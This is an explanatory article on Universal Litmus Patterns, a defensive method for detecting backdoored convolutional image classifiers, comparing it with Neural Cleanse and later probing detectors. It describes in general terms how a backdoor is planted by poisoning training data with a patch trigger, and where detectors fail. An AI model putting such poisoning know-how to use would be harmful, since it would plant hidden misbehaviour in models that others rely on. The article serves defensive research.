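# Universal Litmus Patterns for detecting backdoored neural networks

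## Backdoored networks and the problem of inspecting a finished model

Universal Litmus Patterns (ULPs) are a small set of artificial images used to test whether an image classifier has a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, trained into the network, that appears only when a chosen pattern is in the picture. The tester feeds the ULPs to the network and passes its raw output scores to a second, much simpler classifier, which estimates how likely the network is to be backdoored. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method for convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of image classifier. The method is part of a wider effort to check networks trained by someone else when the tester has little more than the finished model.

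### The sticker on the stop sign

Kolouri and colleagues illustrate the danger with a traffic-sign classifier in a self-driving car. The classifier reads signs correctly, except that it mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it. The sticker is the trigger. Stop signs are the source class, the images the attacker wants misclassified, and speed-limit signs are the target class, the label the attacker wants them given. Much of the literature calls a backdoor a "trojan".

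Planting a backdoor like this requires no change to the network's code. The attacker takes some of the stop-sign images in the training set, pastes a small patch onto each and changes their labels to "speed limit". The other stop signs keep their correct labels. Training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels, and it can match all of them only by learning the usual features of a stop sign and an exception for stop signs that carry the patch. This method follows BadNets, an attack that Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg described in 2017. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), a call for research proposals built around the same stop-sign example, also mentions attacks that edit a network's weights directly or use specially crafted training images whose labels are all correct. It warns that a backdoor can survive when a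 developer adapts an infected network to a new task.

The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on test images it did not see in training. None of those images has the sticker, so none sets off the exception. Kolouri and colleagues made sure that their backdoored networks were as accurate on clean images as their clean networks. Their first set of backdoored traffic-sign networks averaged 99.2% accuracy on clean test images and gave the attacker's chosen answer on 97.2% of images with the trigger. For handwritten digits, the figures were 99.4% and 100%. A buyer who checked only the accuracy on clean images would have accepted all of these networks.

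It is also impractical for the buyer to test every possible trigger. A five-by-five patch of black and white pixels has 2²⁵ possible patterns, about 33.6 million, and varying the colour, size or position adds more.

Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with two related kinds of attack. In an adversarial attack, the attacker leaves an honestly trained network unchanged and alters an input until the network gets it wrong. Other poisoning attacks corrupt the training data to make the network generally worse, which an accuracy test would detect. A backdoor attack requires tampering with the network, and is useful to the attacker only if the network still performs well.

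### What the defender has to work with

In the ULP paper, the defender has received a finished network from an untrusted party, such as a contractor hired to train it or a website that offers pre-trained models. The defender can run the network on any image, but does not have the poisoned training data and does not know the target class or the type of trigger.

These assumptions rule out much of the earlier work. Some defences searched the training set for outliers, since a stop sign labelled "speed limit" should stand out. Another, by Bryant Chen and colleagues, compared the network's internal activity on images that shared a label. The network labels a genuine speed-limit sign using speed-limit features, but it labels a doctored stop sign using stop-sign features plus the trigger, so the two kinds of image tend to form separate clusters. Both approaches need the poisoned images, which a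 person who downloads a model rarely has.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give the same practical reason for inspecting models after training. Organisations get models from vendors and open repositories, often with little or no knowledge of how they were trained. Even a defender who had the training data might struggle to check it. The Army Research Office's call describes modern training sets, with around a billion items, as impractical to clean or monitor.

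The defender's ignorance is limited to the particular network under inspection. To build a ULP detector, the defender must first assemble a collection of networks labelled clean or backdoored, and whoever makes the backdoored ones must decide what form the attacks take.

### Neural Cleanse

In 2019, the main alternative to using such a collection was *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang, Yao and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It tries to recover the trigger from the network itself, an approach now known as trigger inversion. The defender needs the network, a set of correctly labelled clean images and a fair amount of computing power.

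The idea rests on how much of an image one has to change. Suppose an attacker has trained a digit classifier to read any digit as a 4 whenever a small white square sits in the corner. Making an honest network read every digit as a 7 would take a large alteration, one that paints over most of what distinguishes the other digits. Making this network read every digit as a 4 takes only the square. Wang and colleagues write the relation as

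δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all→i) for every other class i,

where δ(all→t) is the smallest change that sends all inputs to the target class t, and |T| is the size of the trigger. The left-hand inequality holds because the trigger is itself one such change, so the smallest cannot be larger. The right-hand one is an expectation about attackers, who have reason to keep triggers small to avoid notice.

For each class, the defender runs an optimization to search for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images of all the other classes to that class. The optimization adjusts which pixels to overwrite and what colours to put in them, with a penalty on the area covered. A ten-class network yields ten candidate triggers. The defender then compares their sizes with a statistical test for outliers and flags the network if one candidate is abnormally small. The class with the small candidate is the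 probable target, and the candidate itself approximates the attacker's trigger, which helps in repairing the network, whereas the ULP classifier returns only a probability.

So far the defender needs one search per class. The number rises steeply when the attacker limits the trigger to one source class, as in the stop-sign example. Suppose the white square turns 3s into 4s and has no effect on other digits. A search for one small patch that turns every digit into a 4 will miss this backdoor. The defender has to search for a patch that turns 3s into 4s and, not knowing which pair the attacker chose, has to repeat the search for every pair. With K classes there are K(K−1) ordered pairs of source and target, which is 90 for the ten digits and 1,806 for the 43 classes of the German traffic-sign benchmark that Kolouri and colleagues used. Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, has 200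 classes and therefore 39,800 pairs, and the researchers did not run the comparison on it because of the computing it would have taken.

This quadratic growth in computation applies to the pair-by-pair variant of Neural Cleanse that Kolouri and colleagues built as their baseline, although they attribute it to Neural Cleanse itself. Wang and colleagues' standard procedure runs one search per class, and they treat triggers restricted to certain source classes as a separate case. The baseline also assumes the trigger's size is known, drops the penalty on area, and scores a network by how well the attack works for the most successful pair, with no test for outliers in size. Results against this baseline are therefore evidence about a modified form of trigger inversion, and only indirectly about Neural Cleanse as published.

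ULPs are still much faster than the baseline. On one graphics processor, inspecting a traffic-sign network took about 20 milliseconds with ULPs and about 30 minutes with the baseline, which is 90,000 times as long. For digit networks, the times were about 10 milliseconds and three minutes. These times exclude training all the networks that a ULP detector learns from, a step that trigger inversion does not need.

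Clean networks can also have small patches that happen to fool them, and Kolouri and colleagues argue that telling such a patch from a planted trigger takes strong prior assumptions about what triggers look like. The Army Research Office raised a different problem with these pixel-level searches. No fixed set of pixels describes a sticky note on a real stop sign, because the note can appear at different places in the image, at an angle or in poor light.

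### Authors, dates and funding

Kolouri and Hoffmann worked at HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, California, and Saha and Pirsiavash at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). They posted the paper on arXiv on 26 June 2019, the same day HRL filed a provisional patent application. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) added a fourth dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, in the version they published at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in June 2020. HRL filed the full patent application in April 2020 and received US patent 11,550,914, *System and method for detecting backdoor attacks in convolutional neural networks*, on 10 January 2023, with Kolouri and Hoffmann as the only inventors.

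The funding record does not connect ULPs with TrojAI, although people often do. TrojAI is a backdoor detection program run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The ULP paper credits award 60NANB18D279 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the software company SAP, and grant 1845216 from the National Science Foundation, and does not mention IARPA. Only the NIST award might look like TrojAI money, since NIST later ran the program's public leaderboard, but it is too old. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, a preprint about hiding the cause of a classifier's mistake from tools meant to expose it, credited the same award in December 2018. IARPA first presented TrojAI to possible participants in February 2019. It called for proposals on 2 May, with full proposals due on 25 July and selection planned for 1 September, so TrojAI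 had not yet chosen anyone to fund when the ULP paper appeared.

The award probably came from NIST's own research grants. NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) FY2018 Financial Assistance Awards* (2018) includes $149,996 to UMBC for work on the robustness of deep learning against an adversary. The subject and university match, but the list has no award numbers to confirm this. HRL is also not among the program's main contractors, which IARPA (2024) gives as ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. Two UMBC researchers worked on ARM's team, but neither co-wrote the ULP paper.

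### Logits, AUC and cross-entropy loss

ULPs work from a network's logits, the raw scores that a classifier produces for each class before it turns them into probabilities. For example, a network with three classes, "stop", "speed limit" and "yield", might produce logits of 4, 1 and 0 for an image. To get probabilities, the network raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives about 94%, 5% and 2% after rounding. A tester would learn very little from the winning class alone. The logits also show how the network scored the other classes, and a backdoor may leave traces in those scores.

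Judging a detector requires two further measures, AUC and cross-entropy loss. AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Cross-entropy loss is calculated from the probabilities themselves, and lower is better. If the detector assigns probability p to "backdoored", the penalty is −ln p when the model is backdoored and −ln(1−p) when it is clean. The loss is the average penalty over all models, so a detector that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.693.

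The two measures can disagree badly. Here are two invented detectors, each judging the same four models:

| Model | Truth | Detector A | Penalty | Detector B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | backdoored | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 2 | backdoored | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 3 | clean | 0.60 | 0.916 | 0.990 | 4.605 |
| 4 | clean | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average | | | 0.511 | | 2.303 |

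Both detectors correctly rank three of the four possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, failing only on models 2 and 3, so both have an AUC of 0.75. Detector A has a lower cross-entropy than a constant answer of 50%, but detector B's is more than three times as high as that answer's, because it assigned near-certain probabilities to the two models it got wrong. Kolouri and colleagues mainly report AUC, but TrojAI measures accuracy by cross-entropy, so a detector that ranks models well could still score poorly there if its probabilities were overconfident.

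## How the patterns and their classifier are trained

To train a ULP detector, the defender adjusts two things together: the images, and the classifier that judges a network by its responses to them. The weights of the training models, the labelled networks that the detector learns from, stay fixed throughout. The patent held by HRL Laboratories sets out the procedure as a loop:

1. Create M random images and a classifier with random weights.
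2. Run all the images through a training model and record the logits.
3. Join the logits into one list and pass it to the classifier, which returns a probability that the model is backdoored.
4. Compare that probability with the model's true label to get the loss.
5. Use backpropagation to calculate how each classifier weight and each pixel affects the loss, and change them all slightly in the direction that lowers it.
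6. Repeat over the training models until the images settle.

Neural networks are usually trained by backpropagation, which traces an error back from the output to the weights and then changes them. Here, backpropagation traces the error through the whole training model to the pixels of the input image, and changes those pixels while the model's weights stay fixed. The resulting images are the ULPs. Kolouri and colleagues were inspired by universal adversarial perturbations, single alterations that make a network misclassify most of the images they are added to.

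### The objective

In symbols, the training searches for the images z₁ to z_M and the classifier h that minimize

Σₙ L( h( g( fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M) ) ), cₙ ) + λ Σₘ R(zₘ).

The first sum runs over the N training models. For the nth model, fₙ(zₘ) is the list of logits it produces for image zₘ, and cₙ is the model's label, 1 for backdoored and 0 for clean. L is the cross-entropy loss. The second sum runs over the M images and penalizes rough ones.

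The pooling function g combines the logits from the different images. Kolouri and colleagues used concatenation, which puts the lists end to end, so M images and K classes give K × M numbers. They also tried taking each class's highest or average logit across the images. Both methods give only K numbers and don't preserve which image produced which response, and neither did better than concatenation. The HRL Laboratories patent contains speculation that concatenation could become a disadvantage with many images, since the list grows with each one.

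The classifier h is a simple softmax classifier, which multiplies each logit by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. It cannot learn a rule such as "suspicious only if these two logits are both high". The optimization therefore has to find images for which a weighted sum of the logits is enough to separate clean networks from backdoored ones.

Each weight applies to a fixed position in the list, so every network must have the same classes in the same order. A detector trained on classifiers of the ten digits cannot inspect a traffic-sign classifier. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general limitation of probing, which means learning about a network from its outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

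R is the total variation of an image, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, while 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 3. The penalty favours smooth areas over pixel-by-pixel speckle, and λ sets the weight of smoothness relative to accurate classification.

Kolouri and colleagues also applied dropout to the training models, a precaution that the objective does not show. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units each time the network runs, so the same model gave slightly different logits on each pass. Engineers normally use it on the network they are training. Kolouri and colleagues compare their use of it to data augmentation, in which one trains an image classifier on shifted, rotated and flipped copies of each photograph so that it learns to ignore such changes. There was no established way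 to make altered copies of a network, so they used dropout instead. They hoped it would make the patterns less dependent on the architecture of the training models and perhaps on the triggers. They give no results without dropout, so its contribution is unknown.

### Access to the networks

Step 5 of the loop requires gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the loss. Calculating them requires access to the inner workings of every training model, which the defender has, having made or collected those models. To inspect a new network, the defender only needs to run the M finished images through it once each and pass the logits to the classifier. Kolouri and colleagues write that they need only the input-output relationship of the models, but this is true only of the network under inspection.

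A defender could therefore inspect a network through an online interface without having its weights, a benefit Kahana and colleagues also point out for probing in general. The interface would have to return scores for all classes, not just the predicted label.

### A worked example on CIFAR10

CIFAR10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, so ten patterns contain 30,720 adjustable values. When the defender runs the patterns through a network, it produces ten logits for each one, which gives the classifier 100 numbers as input. The classifier has only 101 adjustable values, one weight for each logit and a constant.

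Kolouri and colleagues trained the patterns and classifier on 800 networks, half of them backdoored. This left about 38 adjustable pixel values for each labelled network, enough that the optimization could overfit by finding images that separate these 800 networks by accidental differences and are useless on any others. The total-variation penalty works against this by pushing neighbouring pixels towards similar values, and dropout does so by blurring the accidental differences.

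The researchers tested the detector on 100 clean and 100 backdoored networks held out from training. The backdoored ones used triggers that did not appear in the training models. The detector got an AUC of 1.00. The test networks form 10,000 pairs of one clean and one backdoored network, so an AUC that rounds to 1.00 means the detector ranked at most 50 pairs in the wrong order. Overfitting clearly did not ruin the detector's performance on new networks made the same way.

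### Detection results

Kolouri and colleagues used 8,800 networks in their main experiments. They used two architectures for the traffic-sign dataset (GTSRB): one similar to VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, and one similar to ResNet, which adds shortcuts between layers. The table gives the AUC on held-out networks. The network counts include training and test networks.

| Dataset and architecture | Clean + backdoored networks | 1 ULP | 5 ULPs | 10 ULPs | Neural Cleanse baseline | Noise images (1 / 5 / 10) |
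|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, VGG-like | 900 + 900 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.90 / 0.86 |
| CIFAR10, VGG-like | 500 + 500 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.68 / 0.59 |
| GTSRB, VGG-like | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 / 0.59 / 0.54 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-like | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 | not run | 0.56 / 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | not run | 0.61 / 0.50 / 0.54 |

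Most of the gain comes from increasing the number of patterns from one to five. On the ResNet-like traffic-sign networks, a single ULP was barely better than guessing, and five raised the AUC to 0.96. Going from five to ten added at most 0.02, and on Tiny-ImageNet it lowered the AUC by 0.02. That drop could be chance, or it could be overfitting, since with 200 classes, ten patterns give the classifier 2,000 inputs, as many as there were networks in the whole collection.

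The digits and the CIFAR10 photographs were probably the easier tests, because the attacker always put the trigger in one of the four corners. On the traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, the trigger could appear in many places.

The comparison with Neural Cleanse also depends on the number of patterns. One ULP only roughly matched the baseline on digits (0.94 each) and traffic signs (0.75 against 0.74), while five or more had a large advantage. Because the baseline was a modified version of Neural Cleanse, its AUC of 0.59 on CIFAR10 doesn't reliably show how well the published method detects patch triggers. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the official code on a wide range of attacks and found that it did well against simple patches and badly against more complex triggers.

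The CIFAR10 networks averaged 79.5% accuracy on clean images, and the Tiny-ImageNet networks averaged 45.1%. These accuracies are modest, so the results don't show how well ULPs work on more accurate classifiers for the same datasets.

The backdoors were strong by default because the ratio of doctored to clean images in training was 50%. A real attacker might use far fewer doctored images to avoid notice. On the digits, Kolouri and colleagues lowered the ratio in steps to 1% and compared five ULPs with five noise images. Detection with ULPs stayed above 95%, while detection with noise fell to almost 60%.

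### The cost of the training models

The baseline takes 30 minutes to inspect each traffic-sign network, longer than ULPs take, but it can start at once. The ULP detector first needs a collection of trained networks, 2,000 in this case. Kolouri and colleagues do not report how long these took to train. If each took 15 minutes, the collection would take 500 hours of computing, enough to inspect 1,000 networks with the baseline. Half of the collection served only to test the detector, so a defender willing to skip the test could halve that time.

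ULPs compare less favorably where trigger inversion is faster. On CIFAR10, the baseline needed about four minutes per network and ULPs about 18 milliseconds. At the same assumed 15 minutes each, training the 1,000 CIFAR10 networks would take as much time as 3,750 baseline inspections.

Optimizing the patterns takes further computation, because every step runs forward and backward through several training models. Kahana and colleagues say this requires about as much computing as training one such model, which they see as an obstacle to probing very large models. ULPs therefore suit a defender who expects to check many networks that do the same task, such as the operator of a model repository. For a company checking a single purchased model, trigger inversion could easily take less computation.

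### Would random images do as well?

Kolouri and colleagues used the noise images in the table to test whether optimizing the patterns improves detection. They gave every pixel a random value from 0 to 255, ran these images through the same networks and trained the same kind of classifier on the logits, so only the images differed. On digits, one noise image did as well as one ULP, which surprised the researchers. On the other datasets, noise images never scored above 0.68, while five ULPs scored at least 0.88.

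Learning the test inputs also helped another detector, described in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019). The paper reports that leaving the inputs untuned lowered the AUC by as much as 30%.

Noise can nonetheless reveal some backdoors. Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, fed networks images of white noise and counted how many they classified with more than 95% confidence. A clean CIFAR10 network classified 18.9% of the images this confidently, compared with 93.6% to 99.9% for five networks with a backdoor triggered by a small patch. The backdoored networks tended to assign the noise to the backdoor's target class, which acted as a "sink".

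Two differences could explain why noise worked better here than in the ULP paper. Erichson and colleagues used triggers that worked on images of any class, whereas each backdoor in the ULP study had a single source class. They also computed a statistic over many noise images, while the ULP baseline used at most ten. But their evidence is weaker. They chose the noise level after seeing where backdoored and clean networks differed. They also compared each group of backdoored networks with only one clean network, so their results don't show how much clean networks vary, which determines the rate of false alarms.

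Kahana and colleagues raise a more general doubt about whether optimizing the images helps. They started with a method very close to ULPs, in which they optimized the input images directly, concatenated the outputs and trained a classifier on them. In one task, unrelated to backdoors like the others, they predicted the accuracy of CIFAR10 networks without any test photographs. They then replaced the learned images with "dead leaves" images, which are computer-generated pictures of random overlapping shapes, and retrained only the classifier. The accuracy predictions were about as good as before.

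The unlearned inputs did even better in a task built on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Each network encoded one picture by returning the brightness at any given position, and the classifier had to name the type of clothing. It was right 80.8% of the time with 128 learned positions and 85.6% with 128 random ones.

Kahana and colleagues blame overfitting, which is also a risk for ULPs, judging by the CIFAR10 arithmetic. Their remedy, ProbeGen, learns a short code for each input and a single generator that turns all the codes into inputs, rather than adjusting each input separately. The generator has several layers but no non-linear steps between them, which limits what it can produce. For images, the layers are convolutional, which encourages local structure. ProbeGen raised accuracy on the clothing task to 87.7%. In a second accuracy-prediction task, on CIFAR10 networks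 of varied design, 16 ProbeGen images gave a rank correlation of 0.926, compared with 0.889 for 128 directly learned images, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

These findings do not contradict the ULP results. A network's accuracy affects its response to almost any image, and Kahana and colleagues could predict accuracy fairly well just from how evenly a network spread its probabilities over the classes. A backdoored network behaves normally on most inputs, so exposing the backdoor may take a more specific image. ULPs also have the total-variation penalty, which the plain method in the ProbeGen study lacked. But the comparison does reveal a gap in the ULP experiments. Independent random pixels are a weak baseline, and Kolouri and colleagues did not try unlearned images with shapes and edges, so the table may overstate how much the optimization contributes.

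### Why the patterns work

Kolouri and colleagues offer an intuition for their results. A convolutional network recognizes objects by combinations of features, largely regardless of where they appear in the image, and a backdoored network has learned the trigger as a key feature of the target class. They suggest that each ULP becomes "a collection of a wide variety of triggers" during optimization, so some part of it is likely to resemble whichever trigger a network was trained on and provoke a response.

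None of the paper's experiments tests this explanation directly. The paper shows the ten patterns for Tiny-ImageNet but does not measure whether they contain anything like the triggers, or report whether a ULP raises the logit of the attacker's target class, as the explanation predicts. The failure of noise shows that the content of the images matters, but not that the content is triggers. The patterns also work on triggers that the optimization had no access to, which is hard to explain if they are a literal collection of triggers. They would have to contain features that many small patches share.

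The best circumstantial support comes from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, where the tuned inputs for digit networks concentrated on small local patterns. The paper speculates that this happened because most of its training models had small triggers.

Yu and colleagues offer a rival explanation that does not involve triggers. They argue that planting a backdoor enlarges or distorts the region that a network assigns to the target class. Their detector, HTell, skips input images and feeds random numbers directly into the network's head, the final layers that turn features into logits. It flags the network if one class receives an abnormal share of the probability. On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, HTell caught 99.03% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per network. Random numbers contain no copy of the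 trigger, so a backdoor must be able to leave a trace that does not depend on one. HTell still needs labelled networks, 485 backdoored and 85 clean, to set its thresholds.

ULPs may work because they fall in the same enlarged region, which optimization would reach more reliably than noise does. However, most of the attacks that Yu and colleagues studied work on images of any class, and a backdoor limited to one source class may distort the network less. The target class would have a high logit under both explanations, so measuring the logit alone would not distinguish between them. A better test would be to cut any trigger-like patches out of the ULPs and see whether detection fails.

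### Later work on learned probes

Research since ProbeGen has mostly moved towards methods that use a network's weights or hidden layers. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) applies learned probes to the weights of a single layer. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) took networks adapted from a common pretrained model and probed only the difference between each network's weights and the original's. For one group of ResNets, this raised accuracy at identifying the classes in a network's training data from 91.1% to 96.8%. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) kept learned inputs but recorded the response of every hidden layer as well as the output, and beat ProbeGen on all the accuracy-prediction tasks they tried. Neither of the last two studies included backdoor detection in its main experiments, and both methods lose the advantage of needing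 only a network's outputs.

Sarangi and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of test inputs, such as a set of ULPs, there are two different ReLU networks that give identical outputs on all of them. ReLUs, the standard units in VGG and ResNet, output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The proof constructs a network whose output is zero everywhere except for a narrow bump between the test inputs. A backdoored network similarly departs from normal behaviour only on a small set of images.

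A second, more encouraging theorem in the paper shows that if two ReLU networks agree on enough randomly drawn inputs, they are very likely to be close on average over all such inputs. But images with the trigger are so rare among ordinary images that a backdoor hardly affects the average. For networks with smoother units, a finite set of inputs is enough to tell any two apart, but the guarantee requires 2n + 1 inputs for a network with n parameters, or 2,000,001 for a network with a million. Ten ULPs have no such guarantee, and they can work only because training a backdoor into a network usually also changes its responses to images without the trigger.

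## What happens when the inspected model differs from the training models

In the main experiments, Kolouri and colleagues tested the detector on networks that had the same architecture, dataset, trigger size and method of inserting triggers as the networks they had trained it on. A defender who receives a network from a stranger can rely on few of these similarities.

### New triggers

For each dataset, Kolouri and colleagues made 20 triggers by hand, used ten in the training models and kept the other ten for the test models. For the traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, the test models also had new pairs of source and target class. The detector still reached AUCs of up to 0.96 on these two datasets, which shows that it had learned something more general than particular triggers or pairs.

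The new triggers were still much like the old ones, since all were small square patches, 7×7 pixels on Tiny-ImageNet and 5×5 on the other datasets. To test whether size matters, Kolouri and colleagues trained five ULPs on traffic-sign networks with 7×7 triggers and used them to inspect networks with 5×5 triggers. The AUC was 0.83, and the reverse gave 0.80. When both sets of networks had 5×5 triggers, five ULPs scored 0.88 on VGG-like networks and 0.96 on ResNet-like ones. They do not report which architecture they used in the size experiment, so the two-pixel difference per side lowered the AUC by somewhere between 0.05 and 0.16.

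ULPs also detected the weak backdoors in the digit networks. However, Kolouri and colleagues describe repeating the detection experiment at each ratio of doctored to clean images, which suggests that they trained new patterns each time, on networks with equally weak backdoors. If so, ULPs can learn to detect weak backdoors, but nobody knows whether patterns trained on strong backdoors would also detect weak ones.

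### Rerunning the original test

Hussein, Subramaniam Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024) got much lower AUCs than the original paper on the same networks. For *TRIGS*, they ran the code released by Kolouri and colleagues on the CIFAR10 and Tiny-ImageNet networks released with it, using the number of patterns that had worked best in the original paper. They optimized ten separate sets of patterns for each dataset and averaged the results. The AUC was 0.64 on CIFAR10, compared with 1.00 in the original paper, and 0.74 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.94. The standard deviations were 0.06 and 0.075, so one unlucky run does not explain the gap.

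Hussein and colleagues were promoting their own detector, TRIGS, which is a reason for some caution. Their network counts also differ from those in the ULP paper. For CIFAR10, they list 500 clean and 500 backdoored training models, while the ULP paper lists 400 of each. But the backdoors in these networks were detectable, since the best version of TRIGS had AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00 on the same two collections. TRIGS searches for images that push each class's logit as high or as low as possible, then uses those images to classify the network.

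Hussein and colleagues do not explain why the ULP results failed to reproduce. Until someone does, low ULP scores in other groups' experiments are hard to interpret, because the change in the networks may be responsible or the detector may have been working badly to begin with.

### New architectures

Kolouri and colleagues used traffic-sign classifiers to test whether ULPs work on new architectures. They trained 600 VGG-like networks with random depths and layer widths and 400 similarly varied ResNet-like networks, half of each group backdoored. They then inspected these networks with ten ULPs trained on a single fixed architecture. The ULPs still worked on the random variants. They also worked, though less well, when trained on VGG-like networks and applied to ResNet-like ones, or the reverse. The researchers therefore recommend training ULPs on the type of architecture one expects to inspect.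 They report these results only as curves, without AUCs, so the size of the loss is unclear.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *ARCGEN* and found serious losses in detection performance. For each of three datasets, they trained a ULP detector on 1,536 networks, divided equally among a simple convolutional network, SENet18 and ResNet18. The triggers in the backdoored training models varied randomly in pattern, size and transparency. They then tested each detector on the same three architectures and on three compact ones that were not used in training. The table gives the AUCs for ULPs.

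| Dataset and trigger | Simple CNN (seen) | SENet18 (seen) | ResNet18 (seen) | MobileNetV2 (new) | ShuffleNetV2 (new) | EfficientNetB0 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, patch | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Digits, patch | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR10, patch | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Digits, stripes | – | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

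The detector usually did worse on new architectures, and it did worst on EfficientNetB0. Its AUC for that architecture on the traffic signs was 0.32, which is worse than guessing and means it usually rated clean networks as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Reversing its verdicts would have helped, but a defender can't know when to do that.

In the last row, the trigger was a pattern of faint stripes across the whole image, a type of attack absent from the training models. The range from 0.83 to 0.42 therefore reflects changes in both architecture and trigger type. Compared with patches on the same architecture, the stripes lowered the AUC by 0.14 on ResNet18 and 0.25 on MobileNetV2, but slightly raised it on SENet18 and ShuffleNetV2.

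On CIFAR10, the detector was close to guessing even on SENet18 and ResNet18, which it had trained on, so unfamiliar architectures cannot be the whole problem. Training on several architectures together seems to be partly responsible. In another experiment on the traffic signs, Yang and colleagues trained ULPs only on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. The AUCs were 0.78 and 0.79 on those two, and similar on ShuffleNetV2 (0.82) and EfficientNetB0 (0.76), which were new to the detector. When they added simple convolutional networks to the training models, the AUC on simple networks rose from 0.47 to 0.93, but it fell on all five other architectures, to 0.63 on ShuffleNetV2 and 0.52 on EfficientNetB0.

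The ULP classifier's simplicity may explain this, since it uses one set of logit weights for every architecture. Yang and colleagues plotted the outputs of different networks on ULPs and found that the networks clustered by architecture. A boundary that separates clean from backdoored networks in one cluster may not separate them in another. If the simple networks were the easiest to separate, the optimization may have produced patterns that worked well on them but worse on the rest.

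Yang and colleagues' own detector, ArcGen, is designed to remove the differences between architectures before it classifies a network. It passes the network's outputs through two extra layers. During training, a second classifier learns to identify the architecture from the result, and ArcGen adjusts the patterns and layers to make that classifier fail. ArcGen also makes the results more similar for networks that have the same backdoor but different architectures. For patch triggers on the traffic signs, this raised the AUC to 0.94 on MobileNetV2 and 0.84 on ShuffleNetV2, but the AUC was only 0.62 on EfficientNetB0.

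The comparison seems reasonably careful. Yang and colleagues trained ULPs for 500 passes through the training models, which took almost six hours, and ArcGen for only 300. They also report how long the training models took to produce, which ULP papers seldom do. Each network took an average of 15 minutes to train, so the 1,536 networks took 48 hours on eight graphics cards.

There is less evidence on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, instead of scanning it with convolutional filters. Hussein and colleagues built 1,200 of them to classify the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Their results table has no ULP score for them because the optimization took too much computing and did not converge. TRIGS had an AUC of 0.94. The difficulty with ULPs may come from scale rather than the transformer design, since the networks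 were also much larger than those in the ULP paper and had five times as many classes as Tiny-ImageNet. A single ULP would produce 1,000 logits, as many as there were training models.

### Fewer training models

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, tested ULPs on far smaller collections of networks. Four of the five collections had 120 or 140 networks, with 80% used for training, so the detector had about 100 labelled examples, compared with the 800 or more that Kolouri and colleagues had used.

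On these four sets, ULPs had AUCs of 0.52, 0.54, 0.55 and 0.71. New triggers are an unlikely cause because Zheng and colleagues used the same trigger shape, a reversed Greek letter lambda in a corner of the image, in all the backdoored networks in these sets. A shortage of training models is a better explanation. With 96 training models, ten patterns for CIFAR10 have 320 adjustable pixel values per training model, compared with 38 in the original experiment, which makes overfitting much more likely. The test sets were also small, with 24 to 28 networks each, and the AUC on one set varied by 0.14 between runs.

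ULPs did better on the fifth set, with an AUC of 0.81, although the set had only 111 networks and used a supposedly stealthier attack. The attacker added faint triggers to correctly labeled images. But every backdoored network had the same target class, so the detector could look for an oddity in one logit. The set was also easy in other ways, since a simple classifier based on correlations between neurons separated the clean and backdoored networks perfectly.

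With only about 100 networks, Zheng and colleagues' own method had AUCs of 0.89 to 1.00 on the five sets. It measures which neurons tend to be active together and looks for unusually strong links between early and late layers, a shortcut that backdoors seem to create. Unlike ULPs, it needs access to the network's internal activity and a few clean images.

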